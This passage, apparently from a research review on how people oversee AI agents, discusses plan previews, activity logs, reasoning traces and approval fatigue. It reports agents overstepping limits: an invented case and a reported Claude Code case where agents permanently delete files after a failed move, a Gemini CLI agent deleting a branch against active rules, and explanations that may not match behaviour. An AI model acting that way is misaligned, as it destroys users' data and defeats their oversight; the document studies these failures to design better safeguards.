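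Someone can explain perfectly why an agent deleted a folder without having expected it to do so. PISTA's early prototype showed each step, but five of the eight people who tried it hesitated to make corrections because they could not predict the effects on later steps. PISTA's branches made a wrong guess about those effects easier to reverse, but did not necessarily help people guess more accurately.

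Pochampally and colleagues came closer when they asked students how well they had understood what OpenClaw would do before it acted. Average ratings ranged from 3.20 out of 5 for the email to 4.00 for finding the deadline, and did not differ significantly between tasks. But people who are confident and wrong about the next step would also give a high rating.

There is some evidence that live feedback can help people catch a mistake partway through. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, tested Sidecar, a panel beside an agent's chat that picks out decisions from the agent's work and suggests ideas to consider. Sixteen people used an agent with and without Sidecar to make short videos or simple web applications. With Sidecar, six discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. People also spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser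 tabs with the panel, and 35% without it.

The extra involvement raised the median rating for mental demand from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. People found suggestions tiring when they came too quickly or concerned steps too far ahead, and one participant said "thinking one step ahead is comfortable". The kind of full forecast that What's Next Diagrams or the transparency model call for may therefore be too much to show all the time.

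To measure anticipation, researchers could pause an agent partway through a task and ask which files it will change next.

### A locked file changes the plan

An invented example shows what different displays can tell a user before a deletion. The user asks an agent to tidy a project folder, and this is what happens:

1. The agent proposes to move a folder called "Drafts", which contains 40 files, into an archive. The user approves.
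2. The move fails because another program has locked one of the files, a budget.
3. The agent decides to copy the folder to the archive and then delete the original. It copies 39 files but can't copy the budget.
4. Twenty seconds later, the other program releases the budget. The agent deletes the original folder, including the only copy of that file.

| Display | What it tells the user before the deletion | Chance to prevent it |
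|---|---|---|
| One-time preview | The agent will move the folder | None, because the preview shows the old plan |
| Running log | The move failed, and the agent copied 39 of 40 files | About 20 seconds, if the user is watching and guesses that a deletion comes next |
| Marked plan revision with a pause | "Move" has become "copy, then delete" because the budget is locked | As long as the user needs |

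The preview was accurate when the user approved it, and it could easily make them less likely to watch the log. The log contains every fact needed to see the danger, but the user has to connect them, which is the same weakness a mode annunciator has. With the marked revision, the user sees an unexpected deletion, which is reason enough to close the other program and tell the agent to try the move again, even if they didn't foresee that the copy would be incomplete.

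The agent needs to pause after announcing the revision, because if it continued, a user who had stepped away would still lose the file.

A revision can be marked only if the agent changes the written plan. An agent might treat copying and deleting as another way to carry out the "move" step and leave the plan's wording unchanged, so there would be nothing to mark. Plover's test for being stuck would probably miss this too, because the agent is trying something new and making progress.

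Something similar seems to have happened in one of Yan's cases, though the only evidence is the user's account. A Claude Code agent failed to move some folders because the destination was not empty, then permanently deleted the originals. The user lost five project directories and had no backup. Earlier in the session, the agent had moved files to the trash, where the user could have recovered them.

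In a safer design, separate software could compare each command with the plan the user approved and pause before any deletion that the plan did not include, so the user would not have to rely on the agent to report its own change of plan. The software could also move files to the trash instead of permanently deleting them, so that even a mistake the user approved could be reversed.

### When the plan and the action do not match

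An agent can show a correct plan and still carry it out wrongly. For example, it might plan to choose a supplier from a list and then click the wrong list, which is why Plover lets users mark the right list on a screenshot. The agent's explanation may also be misleading. Feng and colleagues warn that visible reasoning helps only if it faithfully reflects the process that produces the agent's behaviour.

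Sometimes an agent states a bad plan and follows it exactly. Sabouri and colleagues cite a finding by He and colleagues that plausible but flawed plans easily misled users.

A tool can also wrongly show that a control is working. One Gemini CLI user wrote rules against dangerous commands, including deleting a branch (a separate line of work in a code project). The agent deleted a branch twice even though the tool listed 14 of these rules as active, so checking the settings more carefully would not have helped.

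The tests of Plover, PISTA and AgentGUI did not measure how often agents departed from their displayed plans, so they do not show how far users can rely on those plans. Designers can make previews more reliable by building them from the action itself. Pochampally and colleagues suggest showing the actual email before the agent sends it, or the exact changes to a file before the agent saves them. Such a preview is accurate even if the agent misdescribes its intentions, provided that the software then does exactly what it showed.

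### Long reasoning traces

Many agents can also display a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working through a problem. When an agent shows the whole trace, the useful part can be hard to find. Ten of the 12 regular agent users Pu and colleagues interviewed said they often watched an agent work, and most found the traces hard to follow. Pu and colleagues also cite Fernandes and colleagues, who found that long traces could make people perform worse and leave them with a poor sense of how well they were doing.

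People's preferences are an unreliable guide to which format works. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study with 50 participants, found that the formats people preferred did not make them better at checking answers. Simpler step-by-step traces were better for detecting errors and locating them. In user studies for *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek R1's raw traces as harder to interpret than summaries, explanations written afterwards, or traces that software generated to be correct.

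Both papers concern reasoning about answers, so they are only indirect evidence about plans for action. They still support showing a short list of intended steps, with the full trace available to anyone who wants to investigate.

### Approving without looking

Asking for approval before every action would have caught the deletion in the example, if the user had read the request. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 regular users of AI described sometimes accepting its work without properly evaluating it, for example by skimming summaries or approving commands without examining them. One said a long exchange could consist mostly of replies such as "yes" and "no". Repeated success made checking seem less worthwhile.

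The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. People readily identified the faults when a test visibly failed, but when the code passed the available checks despite a hidden defect, they often missed it and remained confident. This suggests that people will give little scrutiny to a request that looks routine, even when they feel careful. The experiment tested code review, so it doesn't show how quickly attention declines over repeated approval requests.

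If an agent asked for approval less often, the user could spend more time on each request. Suppose an agent tidying a folder makes 60 tool calls, three of which delete or overwrite something. Approving every call at five seconds each takes five minutes. If the agent asked only about the three risky calls, the user could spend 100 seconds on each in the same total time.

The students' ratings support this kind of selection, since the students strongly wanted to approve the email but were much less concerned with approving file searches or schedule planning. Pochampally and colleagues suggest letting users set different rules for different actions, such as always asking before sending an email and never asking before a search. They warn that too many options could lead people to choose overly loose or strict settings. For side effects such as the unexpected schedule file, they recommend a visible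 activity log, which would inform the user without requiring another click.
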